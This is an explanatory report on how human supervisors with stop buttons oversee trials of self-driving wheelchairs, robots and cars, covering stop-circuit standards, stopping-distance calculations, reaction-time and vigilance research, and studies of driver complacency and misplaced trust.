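# Human supervision with a stop control in public trials of self-driving mobility devices

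## Self-driving mobility devices and how people supervise them in trials

A self-driving mobility device is a machine that carries a person or goods over the ground with nobody steering it. Wheelchairs, passenger pods, pavement delivery robots, shuttles and cars all come in self-driving versions. An organisation that tests one in public normally assigns a supervisor, who watches the device and intervenes when needed. In the simplest case, the supervisor presses a button that stops it.

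Self-driving wheelchairs at Changi Airport in Singapore carry passengers through the transit area at 3.5 km/h, a walking pace. Each chair gives off a soft musical hum to alert other travellers and moves only when the passenger's seat belt is fastened. The passenger can press an emergency stop button or call for help. The ride from the farthest end of Terminal 3 to the shops takes 15 to 20 minutes, and a supervisor monitors it from a control centre, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous wheelchairs available at Changi Airport for transfer passengers with walking difficulties* (2026). The chairs went into regular service in August 2026 after more than a year of trials. SATS (2026), the ground handling company that runs them, says more than 13,000 passengers have used them since the trials began. During the trials, SATS also had trained staff on hand throughout each journey.

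The chair has its own sensors for obstacles and people, and the passenger has a stop button. How much the person in the control centre adds to the safety of that ride depends on the kind of machine, what the supervisor can see, and what the controls let the supervisor do about it. SATS describes the supervisor's task as monitoring but doesn't say what the supervisor can make the chair do, or how often anyone stepped in during the trials. The count of 13,000 passengers therefore measures use and doesn't show whether any ride needed a human.

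### The devices

Speed and mass determine how much harm a mistake can do. Self-driving wheelchairs are at the low end of both. *Towards Real-World Applications with an Autonomous Powered Wheelchair* (Arreghini, Giusti and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype built on a commercial self-balancing chair. It weighs 70 kg, carries up to 120 kg and can reach 20 km/h, though the researchers capped it at 1 m/s and left the seat empty. Pavement delivery robots also move among pedestrians, but they carry goods, so there is no rider who could be hurt by a sudden stop or press a stop button. Pods and shuttles carry passengers and weigh much more, and some have no driver's seat. Cars travel at road speeds. The heaviest group includes lorries and the self-driving baggage tractors at Changi, which tow up to 10 tonnes. California classes vehicles as heavy-duty from 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) gross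 weight, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

A moving device's energy in a collision is half its mass times the square of its speed. The prototype wheelchair weighs 190 kg fully loaded, so it has 95 joules at 1 m/s and about 2,900 joules at 20 km/h. A 1.5-tonne car at 50 km/h has about 145,000 joules. Most of the evidence on how well supervisors perform comes from cars and shuttles, and this difference in energy is one reason not to apply it directly to wheelchairs.

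A slow device doesn't always give its supervisor more time to react. The time available is the distance to the danger divided by the speed, and devices that work in crowds are slow but have people very close to them. A wheelchair moving at 1 m/s with a pedestrian one metre ahead leaves one second, while a car moving at 50 km/h with a pedestrian 40 metres ahead leaves nearly three.

Most self-driving mobility devices sense, plan and brake in roughly the same way. A lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and usually some cameras scan the surroundings several times a second. The software compares the scan with a stored map to work out where the device is, and plans a route to the destination. A second, faster planner chooses the next second or two of movement to avoid obstacles the sensors have detected. *Smart Wheelchair with Semi- and Fully Autonomous Navigation* (Mandel, Janssen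 and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair tested with riders and a small crowd. Its faster planner simulates 375 candidate paths up to 1.68 seconds ahead, 25 times a second. A separate program then checks each driving command, 50 times a second, against a safety zone around the chair whose size depends on the current speed. If an obstacle lies inside the zone, the program steers towards free space, or brakes in time to stop if there is none.

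The device stops for what it detects, so the supervisor matters mostly for what it misses or misjudges. Mandel and colleagues describe some possible causes of such errors. Their chair treats a person exactly as it treats a piece of furniture, its depth cameras struggle in strong direct sunlight, and its detection of holes in the ground needs more work before the chair goes outdoors.

Because of these limits, makers design every device for particular places, speeds, weather and traffic. These are its operating conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, gives geography, traffic, speed and roadways as typical limits. At Changi the operating conditions include fixed indoor routes and a walking pace, and SATS accepts only riders who can walk short distances by themselves. This last requirement matters for safety as well as demand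 for the service, because a rider who can walk can get up and leave a stranded chair.

### What the supervisor can see and do

Supervision takes three main forms, and real trials often mix them.

The simplest form of supervision is a stop control, a button, switch or radio transmitter that can halt the device but cannot steer it. In the experiments by Arreghini and colleagues, an operator watched the wheelchair and could interrupt it from a computer at any moment. This cut off the stream of driving commands, and the system ordered a stop after 0.25 seconds without a new one. Someone standing near the device, as in a laboratory or a corridor, sees it and the people around it directly, often from a better angle than its sensors have. But they can't see what the device has detected or where it is set to go next unless a screen shows it.

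The UK government's *Code of Practice* (2023) for trials generally expects a supervisor who can take control of the vehicle at any time. Away from public roads, it accepts a person who can only apply an emergency stop, provided the vehicle can do no more than 15 mph (24 km/h). These requirements are from the 2023 text. The update history of the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019) shows a revision on 24 June 2026 to simplify and clarify the requirements for safety drivers. The 15 mph limit covers a wide range of speeds, and the same loaded wheelchair has nearly 50 times as much kinetic energy at 15 mph as at the speed of the Changi chairs.

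A safety driver has full driving controls, usually in the driving seat, and can brake, steer or accelerate to avoid a hazard. TRL's *Published Project Report PPR929* describes a typical arrangement, in which ordinary type-approved passenger vehicles are trialled on UK public roads with a trained safety driver always inside, who has the same view as any motorist. Being able to steer and accelerate as well as brake is very useful at speed, when stopping suddenly may be the wrong response. It also makes the job harder, because the safety driver must decide what to do as well as when to do it, and must always know whether they or the software is driving.

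The person driving does not have to be on board. Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, designed a wheelchair that a remote operator drives over the internet, using a dashboard that shows four camera feeds and an obstacle map. In their design, an emergency stop button has the highest priority, followed by the chair's own obstacle sensors, which can stop the chair but never move it, then the rider's joystick, and finally the remote operator. This puts the people and sensors nearest the danger above the operator, who depends on a network connection. Chandra and colleagues have built only a scaled-down prototype, and much of the safety behaviour has been specified but not yet implemented.

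In remote assistance, the device keeps driving itself while a person at a distance gives it advice or permission, typically after the device sends a request. SAE, the engineering association whose standard J3016 supplies much of the vocabulary of automated driving, distinguishes this from remote driving, in which a human outside the vehicle takes control. Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems with more clarity* (2021) notes that SAE does not count remote driving as automated driving.

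Changi Airport's baggage tractors are an example of remote assistance, with one operator relying on alerts to supervise two tractors. A tractor that meets an obstacle goes round it if there is room. The Straits Times' *Changi Airport deploys AVs as driverless baggage tractors between T1 and T4* (2026) reports that if the path is blocked, the operator gets an alert and may have to send a team to clear it, because the airport has ruled out remote steering on cybersecurity grounds. The operator can also order an emergency stop. Until November 2025, each tractor also had a safety driver on board.

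Operators who work from alerts are warned of a problem only if the device detects it. A tractor will raise an alert if it detects a blocked path, but not if it fails to detect a person in its path. The emergency stop then helps only if the operator happens to be looking.

### In the loop and on the loop

Strictly speaking, a human is "in the loop" when the device needs their approval before it acts, and "on the loop" when the device acts by itself while the human watches and can veto. A practical test is whether the device waits (in the loop) or carries on (on the loop) if the human does nothing. People often describe all of these arrangements as having a "human in the loop".

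Most trial supervisors are "on the loop", meaning that they watch the device and can intervene but don approve each movement. The UK government's code asks for a person who monitors the vehicle and its surroundings throughout and can take over even when the system has issued no warning. The chair or car keeps going unless the supervisor intervenes, and it receives the same input from a distracted supervisor as from one who has checked everything and is satisfied. Describing these supervisors as "in the loop" is misleading because it suggests that they agreed to each risky movement, when usually they only didn't prevent it.

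A baggage tractor is a partial exception because it waits for a person when its path is blocked, so the operator is in the loop for that one decision. Another is the wheelchair used by Mandel and colleagues, whose riders had to hold a joystick to one side for as long as the chair drove itself. The joystick acts as a dead-man switch, which makes stopping the default, so the chair halts if a rider faints or panics and lets go. But holding the joystick only approves motion in general, so a rider who keeps holding it out of habit also approves a turn that ends in a collision.

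### Four things that have to go right

Suppose a self-driving wheelchair is heading for a child sitting on the floor, and its sensors have missed the child. For the supervisor to prevent an injury, four things must happen. The supervisor must notice the danger. They must decide that it calls for a stop, which means judging that the chair is not about to swerve by itself, even though it has done so many times before. They must act while there is still enough distance for the signal to arrive and the brakes to work. And the stop must lead to a safe state.

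Write N for noticing, D for deciding, A for acting in time and S for a stop that ends safely. Then

$$P(\text{harm prevented}) = P(N)\times P(D\mid N)\times P(A\mid N,D)\times P(S\mid N,D,A)$$

If each of the four steps succeeds 95% of the time, an invented figure, all four succeed together about 81% of the time, so nearly one danger in five still gets past a supervisor who is good at every step. The overall success rate also can't exceed that of the weakest step. If supervisors notice only half of the dangers, a faster button or a better brake cannot raise the total above 50%.

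Formal job descriptions do not determine any of these numbers. SAE (2021) assigns roles by what the design expects of a person, so a driver who has stopped watching the road still has the role of driver. BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), the British specification for trials with a supervisor inside the vehicle, governs the safety case, which is the written argument, with evidence, that a trial can run without unreasonable risk. It also requires the trial organiser to show that people can rely on the override, including in emergencies.

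A minimal risk condition is the safe state a device should reach when it cannot continue, such as standing still at a safe spot. The UK government's code gives slowing down, stopping completely and moving to a safe harbour as examples, and adds that the vehicle should ideally end up where it removes as much of the risk to others as possible. A stop control can't guarantee this because it halts the device wherever it is, which may be the middle of a crossing. J3016 has a separate term, "failure mitigation strategy", for a similar case in which a vehicle comes to a controlled stop in its path because its driving system has broken down or a human has not responded. Some devices also need their motors to stand still. The chair that Arreghini and colleagues used balances like a Segway, so their stop command leaves the motors running to hold it upright.

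A supervisor might not correct a dangerous device failure in time (a missed intervention) or might order a stop when the device would have handled the situation safely (an unneeded stop). Stopping at the slightest doubt leads to fewer missed interventions but more unneeded stops, and waiting to be sure has the opposite effect.

Most stops of a good device will be unneeded, however skilled the supervisor is. If a wheelchair meets 1,000 awkward moments, one of which would end in a collision, a supervisor who stops it 50 times and prevents that collision has done the job perfectly, even though 49 of the stops were unneeded. The supervisor can't tell which 49, because nobody sees what the chair would have done without each stop. Extra stops can also cause problems. When the planning software in the prototype of Arreghini and colleagues briefly halted the chair and then restarted it, the chair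 began to rock, which sometimes disturbed its tracking of the person it was following.

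## From the press of the stop button to standstill

How long a supervisor can wait before stopping a device depends on how quickly it stops once they act. A wheelchair at 6 km/h, a brisk walk, covers 1.7 metres every second. It continues at that speed until the supervisor has decided to stop it and pressed the button, and the signal has reached the brakes.

### How the signal reaches the brakes

The simplest stop control is a button wired into the device. In the usual design, a small current flows through the button while the device runs and holds a larger switch closed. The motors draw their power through that larger switch. Pressing the button interrupts the current, so a spring opens the larger switch and the motors lose power. In many electric wheelchairs, springs apply the brakes unless electricity holds them off, so the loss of power also applies the brakes.

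Most faults in this arrangement, such as a broken wire, a loose plug or a flat battery, interrupt the current and stop the device, just as a press does. The worst exception is a switch whose contacts have welded shut, so careful designers put two switches in series and check both.

Only the passenger or a supervisor within arm's length can reach a wired stop button. Anyone walking a few metres behind needs a radio button. If that button transmits only when pressed, as a car key does, a dead battery goes unnoticed until someone presses the button and the device doesn't respond.

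Machinery makers avoid this with a continuous signal. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets the standard for radio controls on machines in IEC 62745, *Safety of machinery* (2017). Under this standard, the transmitter sends short messages called frames, each with an address, any commands and a code for detecting errors. The receiver on the machine accepts a frame only if the address matches and the error check succeeds. When the operator has no command to give, the transmitter can send "neutral frames", which maintain the link without commanding movement. If valid frames stop arriving, the machine stops automatically. IEC calls this a passive stop, as opposed to an active stop, which somebody orders.

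IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft second edition that may still change, lists going out of range, battery failure and electromagnetic interference as causes of a passive stop. It also sets numerical limits on accepting corrupted messages. One way to comply is to show that when one bit in a thousand arrives wrong, the receiver will accept fewer than one corrupted frame in 100 million. No single hardware fault may disable the stop. When the link comes back, the machine must stay where it is until a person takes a deliberate action, such as releasing a control and pressing it again.

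The draft requires a light or display on the transmitter to show that it is sending. This indicator can't show that the device is receiving the signal, but if the device is still moving, it must be receiving, because it would have stopped without valid frames.

The receiver has to wait briefly after the last valid frame before it treats the link as lost. If this wait is very short, every brief burst of interference stops the device. If it is half a second, a wheelchair at 6 km/h travels another 0.8 metres after the link drops, and a car at 50 km/h nearly 7 metres. This wait doesn't delay an ordinary press while the link is working, because the stop command goes out in the next frame.

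If the supervisor faints while holding the transmitter, the radio link stays intact. The neutral frames keep coming and the device keeps driving, since the frames show only that the battery and the radio work. The remedy is a hold-to-run control, or dead-man switch, such as the joystick on the wheelchair of Mandel and colleagues. Some hold-to-run switches have three positions and let the device move only in the middle one. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the device, because a startled person may clench their hand instead of opening it. Holding a switch against a spring for a whole shift is tiring and unpleasant, and people have been known to tape such switches down, which removes the protection.

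The table compares the three controls, assuming that each acts directly on the power to the motors and that the device has spring-applied brakes.

| What goes wrong | Wired button | Radio stop with continuous signal | Hold-to-run control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device's battery dies | The motors lose power and the brakes close | The motors lose power and the brakes close | The motors lose power and the brakes close |
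| The control's own battery dies | A wired button has no battery | The device stops by itself | A radio version stops the device; a wired one has no battery |
| The link drops or the wire breaks | The device stops | The device stops after a short wait | The device stops, after a short wait if the link is radio |
| The navigation computer hangs | The button works, but someone has to press it | The button works, but someone has to press it | Letting go works, but someone has to let go |
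| The supervisor faints | The device drives on | The device drives on | The device stops when the grip loosens |

None of these controls stops the device by itself when the navigation computer hangs. That requires a timer in the motor controller that halts the motors when new driving commands stop arriving. With the 0.25-second timeout that Arreghini and colleagues used, a wheelchair moving at 1 m/s travels 25 centimetres before it begins to stop. The timer doesn't help if the program that detects obstacles freezes while another program on the same computer keeps repeating the last command to drive forward. The supervisor then has to stop the device.

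### Cutting the power or braking first

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into categories by whether and when they cut the power. The robot maker Universal Robots summarizes them in its documentation page *Stop Categories*. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power on.

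Cutting the power at once, known as a category 0 stop, depends on the fewest things working, since it works even if the motor controller has failed. But a motor without power doesn't necessarily brake. Schneider Electric describes category 0 as an uncontrolled stop, and its manual for one of its drives, *Definitions*, warns people to stay out of the area while a machine coasts down. A delivery robot with no spring-applied brakes could roll down a ramp after a category 0 stop. With such brakes it would stop abruptly, which is fine for parcels, but an equally abrupt stop can throw a wheelchair rider forward.

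A category 1 stop lets the designer choose how hard the device brakes, but the motor controller has to work until the device is standing still. Designers can add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed time. A wheelchair braking from 6 km/h at 1 m/s² needs 1.7 seconds to stop, so the timer might be set to two seconds. If the controller has failed and keeps driving the chair at 6 km/h, the chair travels 3.3 metres before it loses power. That is a large part of the distance the supervisor was trying to save, which is a reason to use a category 0 stop wherever the rider can tolerate it.

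Category 2 suits ordinary pauses, such as waiting for someone to cross, because the motors can hold the device on a slope and it can set off again smoothly. But a fault can move the device while the motors have power, so IEC 60204-1 doesn't allow category 2 for an emergency stop. *Emergency stop considerations*, from a manual by the motor maker JVL, explains that an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine.

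The self-balancing chair used by Arreghini and colleagues can't easily meet that rule. Its stop command leaves the motors running, which makes it a category 2 stop, so it couldn't serve as the emergency stop. Cutting the power at once would tip the chair over. One solution would be to add legs that fold down before the power goes off, which would make the stop category 1.

### What an emergency stop has to do

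ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), is the International Organization for Standardization's standard for the emergency stop. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. It must be available at all times and override everything else the machine is doing, but it must not interfere with other protective functions, such as releasing a trapped person. The machine must stay stopped until somebody deliberately resets it, and the reset itself must not start the machine. On a pavement, this last rule protects a helper who pulls the button back out, because the robot could otherwise drive into them.

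Two of ISO's other requirements fit public trials less well. One is that a person should be able to press the button without first considering the consequences. That makes sense in a factory, where a stationary machine is usually safe, but a supervisor whose shuttle is crossing a railway line has to think about where it will stop.

ISO treats the emergency stop as a complementary measure that must not replace safeguards or other safety functions. In a factory, those safeguards include fences and interlocks, which keep people away from the machine whether or not anyone is watching. A pavement robot has no fence, so it has to rely on its own obstacle detection and a speed limit to protect people. If a trial organiser's main argument for safety is that somebody is holding a stop button, the organiser is using the button as a substitute for safeguards, contrary to ISO's requirement.

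### Why the stop circuit must not depend on the driving software

If the stop command passes through the driving software, one fault can both create the danger and disable the stop.

As an invented example, suppose that the navigation computer hangs once in 1,000 hours of driving and that a separate stop circuit fails once in 1,000 presses. If the two failures are independent, the supervisor will be unable to stop the device during a hang about once in a million hours. If the stop command has to go through the navigation computer, this will happen about once in 1,000 hours, however well made the button is.

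The separation has to extend from the button to the motors. Two buttons on opposite sides of a robot provide no protection against a software fault if both are inputs to the same computer. A well-made radio stop has the same weakness if its receiver only sends a stop request to the navigation computer.

A software stop is still useful because it can be gentler and can choose a better place to halt. The wheelchair used by Mandel and colleagues has both a physical emergency stop and a stop command on the small keypad that riders use to confirm their destination. The keypad is adequate when a rider changes their mind about the destination, but if the navigation freezes, the physical stop is more reliable, provided its circuit bypasses the navigation computer.

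Trial teams can produce the evidence BSI requires about the override directly by deliberately freezing the navigation computer while the device is moving, then pressing the stop button and measuring how far the device travels before it stops. Pressing the button while the computer is working tests much less, because a stop that depends on the software will pass.

### The stopping distance

From the moment the danger becomes visible, the device travels

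$$d = v(t_1+t_2+t_3)+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before it stands still. Here $v$ is its speed, $t_1$ is the time the supervisor takes to notice the danger and decide to stop, $t_2$ is the time they take to press, $t_3$ is the delay between the press and the start of braking, and $a$ is the deceleration. The formula treats the braking as constant, so any time the brakes need to bite belongs in $t_3$. So does the network delay when the supervisor is far away.

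A wheelchair moving at 6 km/h (1.67 m/s), with a total delay of 1.2 seconds and emergency braking of 1 m/s², travels 2.0 metres before the brakes start to work and 1.4 metres while braking, a total of 3.4 metres. A car moving at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a delay of 1.5 seconds and emergency braking of 7 m/s², travels 20.8 metres before the brakes start to work and 13.8 metres while braking, a total of 34.6 metres. The delays and the car's braking rate are assumptions. Both cover about 60% of their stopping distance before they begin to slow down.

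The position of the supervisor's thumb is therefore important. If the supervisor needs half a second to take the transmitter out of a pocket, the wheelchair travels another 0.83 metres. To make up for that distance by braking harder, the chair would have to decelerate at 2.5 m/s² instead of 1 m/s², which would be very rough on the rider.

### How quickly people react

Most of the evidence on reaction times comes from people taking over a self-driving car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined take-over time as the interval between a warning or a critical event on the road and the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The studies reported 520 average times for different experimental conditions, and the mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds.

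Average take-over times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and varied with the task. Drivers who only had to brake when they saw a conspicuous red stop sign averaged 0.87 seconds. In the most urgent situations the mean was 2.25 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and used about 20 seconds of it. Zhang and colleagues point out that people given more time take longer because they check their mirrors and settle into their seats first. A long take-over time therefore doesn't always mean that the driver couldn't have been faster.

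A supervisor gets no warning of a danger that the device has missed. In experiments that directly compared driving with and without a warning, drivers were about 0.6 seconds faster with one. In the pooled data, however, the mean was longer with a warning (2.75 seconds) than without one (2.40 seconds). This is probably because the experiments with warnings tended to involve higher levels of automation, in which drivers didn't have to watch the road and more often had something else to do.

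Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates these influences. For a driver who has to monitor the road, has no other task, gets no warning and faces an urgent danger, it predicts about 1.8 seconds, or about 2.2 seconds if the driver also has to take other road users into account. These figures are probably the closest to a trial supervisor's situation, though only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without a warning.

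The drivers' results need care when applied to someone holding a stop button beside a wheelchair, because that person should respond faster. The drivers started with their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals, whereas a thumb already on the button hardly has to move. The supervisor also doesn't have to choose between braking and steering.

Other features of the experiments make the published times look too short. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over than the first, and most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly. A real supervisor may wait weeks for the first dangerous failure. The averages also leave out people who never reacted. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt, although that could also have made drivers slower than they would be on a road.

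An average also does not show the slow reactions that lead to collisions. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much time is enough, because accidents come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. However, they found that conditions with longer average times had a wider spread of times.

### The spare time of a supervisor who waits

The least disruptive way to supervise is to wait and see whether the device brakes by itself, and to press the button only if it doesn't. But a device that has missed an obstacle looks the same as one that has detected it until the point where it should start braking.

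Suppose the device normally brakes at a rate $b$ and stops a margin $m$ short of the obstacle. It then starts braking at a distance of $v^2/(2b)+m$. A supervisor who waits for that point has only this distance left, and needs the distance $d$ from the stopping formula. Dividing the difference by the speed gives the spare time:

$$t_{\text{spare}} = \frac{m}{v}+\frac{v}{2}\left(\frac{1}{b}-\frac{1}{a}\right)-(t_1+t_2+t_3)$$

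If the result is negative, waiting leads to a collision.

The wheelchair calculation uses normal braking of 0.4 m/s² and a margin of 0.5 metres. Riders in *Effects of deceleration profiles and driving speed on usability and user perception* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) rated 0.4 m/s² best for safety, and the emergency rate of 1 m/s² is the hardest braking tested in that study. The chair starts braking 4.0 metres from the obstacle. The supervisor needs 3.4 metres, leaving just under 0.6 metres, which the chair covers in 0.35 seconds.

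The supervisor needs those 0.35 seconds just to see that something is wrong. In that time, a chair that was braking properly would slow from 6 km/h to 5.5 km/h and end up 2.5 centimetres behind one that wasn't. Nobody walking alongside could reliably tell the two apart. The rider might feel the difference, but braking at 0.4 m/s² is gentle.

The 1.2-second delay is also an average at best. Reaction times have a long tail on the slow side, and in the studies where Zhang and colleagues could compare the two, the mean was about 12% above the median. If the supervisor's total delay follows a log-normal distribution with this skew and a mean of 1.2 seconds, about one press in five comes too late, even with the 0.35 seconds to spare. For 95 presses in 100 to be in time, the supervisor would need 2.36 seconds, which would increase the stopping distance from 3.4 to 5.3 metres. If the supervisor takes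 the 1.8 seconds derived from the driving studies and starts reacting when the chair should have begun to brake, the chair hits the obstacle at about 3.3 km/h.

The calculation for the car assumes normal braking of 4 m/s² and a margin of 2 metres. The car would normally start braking 26.1 metres from the obstacle, but the supervisor needs 34.6 metres to stop it, so the spare time is minus 0.6 seconds. If the supervisor waits for the braking point and then takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 20.8 metres at full speed and has 5.3 metres left to brake. It hits the obstacle at about 39 km/h, with just over 60% of its original kinetic energy. With a reaction time of 1.8 seconds, the collision speed rises to about 48 km/h, so the intervention barely slows the car before impact.

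According to the formula, the car's problem is mostly its firm braking, not its speed. At fixed braking rates, a higher speed usually gives the supervisor more spare time, because the device has to start slowing down further away. If the same car normally braked at 2 m/s², it would start 50 metres out and leave the supervisor 1.1 seconds to spare. The spare time would fall to zero at just under 3 m/s². Going slower doesn't give the wheelchair's supervisor more time either. At 3.5 km/h, the speed of the chairs at Changi Airport, the same assumptions leave only 0.04 seconds, although a late stop does less damage at that speed.

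Trial organisers can give the supervisor more time to notice if a device fails to brake by programming it to brake earlier and more gently than necessary. For the wheelchair, increasing the margin from 0.5 to 1 metre adds 0.3 seconds, nearly doubling the supervisor's time. For a car, the method works on a quiet road with a clear view, but much less well in traffic. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, the car can't start braking gently at 50 metres, and the car and the supervisor have to react at the same moment.

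The supervisor of a device that moves and brakes like an ordinary car therefore has to intervene before any failure is visible. In the example, they must start reacting at 34.6 metres, when a working car would still be driving at full speed. To be sure of preventing every collision, they would have to intervene at every obstacle, and nearly all of those interventions would be unnecessary. In practice, supervisors intervene only when an approach looks suspicious, and accept that they will miss some failures that show no signs in advance.

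A safety driver can intervene early with relatively little disruption, by resting a foot on the brake or slowing down slightly while waiting to see what the car does. For a supervisor who has only a stop control, acting early on a suspicion always brings the device to a complete stop.

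## Why supervisors stop paying attention

A fast reaction helps only once the supervisor has noticed a danger and accepted that it calls for a stop. Suppose again that a self-driving wheelchair is heading for a child its sensors have missed. The supervisor may be reading a message on their phone. They may be watching the chair but thinking about something else, and so fail to notice the child. Or they may see the child but assume that the chair has detected it too.

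Supervisors miss hazards when they look away or look without seeing. Misplaced trust leads them to misjudge whether to stop the chair after they have noticed a hazard, and it is much harder to detect from outside. A camera aimed at a supervisor's face will show that they are looking at a phone, but a supervisor who wrongly trusts the chair looks just like one who is doing the job well.

### Long watches and rare dangers

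During the Second World War, radar operators on British anti-submarine patrols were missing echoes, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth tried to reproduce the problem in a laboratory. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes how volunteers watched a pointer on a blank dial for two hours. The pointer jumped forward one step every second, but about 12 times in each half hour it jumped two steps, and the volunteers had to press a key when they saw this. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter or more in each later half hour.

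Later psychologists argued that part of this decline occurs because people who have watched for a long time and seen almost nothing start to want stronger evidence before they respond. A supervisor who does this orders fewer unneeded stops, which looks like growing skill, but also misses more of the needed ones, which goes unnoticed until there is a failure.

A double jump on Mackworth's dial is faint and brief, so it is easier to miss than a child who stays in view in front of a wheelchair. But Mackworth's volunteers had 24 signals an hour to keep them alert, far more than a trial supervisor gets.

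People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in X-rayed bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

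Fleck and Mitroff found in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that much of this effect disappeared when volunteers could correct their last answer. Many of the misses were hasty responses that people recognised as mistakes a moment later. This is partly reassuring because supervisors can also change their minds, but only while the device still has room to stop.

### Complacency and the other things there are to do

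Psychologists call it complacency when someone checks a machine less than they should because it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced it in volunteers who steered a simple flight simulator and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers noticed about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. When monitoring the gauges was their only job, they noticed nearly all the faults it missed.

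Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They also concluded that it affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

This may not apply to trial supervisors, who often have other work besides walking behind a wheelchair with a stop control, such as logging unusual events, talking to the passenger or explaining the device to curious passers-by. People with only one dull task also tend to find something else to do. A Tesla owner interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described being on the phone or listening to music, and forgetting to nudge the steering wheel until the car beeped and prompted the driver to take over.

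### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of why this problem gets worse as machines get better. Bainbridge, who was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts that the designers can't work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch for failures and take over when one occurs.

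Automation makes both tasks harder. Someone who rarely operates the plant by hand loses the skill and also loses track of what the plant is doing, which takes time to work out again. But they have to take over when something is already wrong and they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge relied on Mackworth's results to argue that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm could do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

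How much of this applies to a trial supervisor depends on the controls. Pressing a stop button takes almost no skill, so the supervisor of a wheelchair has little to forget. A safety driver who must swerve at 70 km/h has more skill to lose, although most safety drivers also drive outside work, which gives them some practice. Both kinds of supervisor need up-to-date knowledge of how the device fails. This is easier to maintain in a trial than with a finished product, because a prototype that makes mistakes every day keeps its supervisor familiar with them. That advantage shrinks as the software improves, and an update can replace familiar mistakes with new ones.

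Bainbridge's point about alertness applies almost unchanged. It doesn't follow, though, that improving the device makes a trial more dangerous. The number of uncorrected failures is

$$U = f \times m$$

where $f$ is the number of dangerous failures and $m$ is the share of them that the supervisor misses. Take some invented figures. A prototype fails dangerously 100 times in 1,000 hours, and its alert supervisor misses 5% of the failures, leaving five uncorrected. A better version fails 20 times, but its bored supervisor misses 30%, leaving six. A third version fails four times, so even a supervisor who is fast asleep can't let more than four through.

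The dangerous stage is therefore the middle one, when the device works well enough that the supervisor stops paying attention but still fails often enough to need supervision. An improvement is certain to reduce uncorrected failures only if it cuts the failure rate by a factor of more than $1/m$, where $m$ is the supervisor's miss rate before the improvement. If the miss rate is 5%, the device must become more than 20 times as reliable. Whether a smaller improvement helps depends on how far the supervisor's attention falls.

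*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes supervised cars, already on sale to the public, that do all the driving to a chosen destination, in most cases without any intervention by the driver. Whether such cars are past the hazardous stage depends on how many of the remaining failures their drivers catch, and a count of trips without intervention doesn't measure that.

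### Drivers who saw the obstacle and waited

The best evidence on misplaced trust comes from a Swedish test-track study, *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018). Each of 106 drivers sat in a Volvo that followed another car at about 70 km/h and drove itself almost perfectly for half an hour. Then the car in front swerved, revealing an inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag in the lane about three seconds ahead. The object had also been briefly visible from a bend some seconds earlier.

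The first 30 drivers had received only a short instruction to supervise. The Volvo braked by itself for these drivers, and only one steered before the car braked. During the half hour, 11 of the 30 looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, the longest for 39.6 seconds. One driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

With the other 76 drivers, the Volvo didn't brake, so only they could prevent a collision. They also had more help. Sixteen of them read a two-page manual about the car's limits and their own responsibility, and got a warning whenever they looked away for too long. With this help, none of the 16 looked away for more than eight seconds. But when the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, six of them didn't correct it. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 ran into the rubbish bag, though all five had been looking at the road ahead for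 the last five seconds.

The remaining 60 were told explicitly, in classroom training about a week beforehand, that the car would not brake for certain obstacles. Half of them also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Sixteen of the 60 still crashed. Altogether, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit an object they were looking at.

One driver was about to steer but held back, later telling the researchers, "I thought the car would steer away from the bag". In the group of 16, the five drivers who hit the bag rated their trust in the car at an average of 6.2 on a seven-point scale, and the 11 who avoided it averaged 3.5. All 16 gave their ratings after the event, so the outcome may have influenced their answers.

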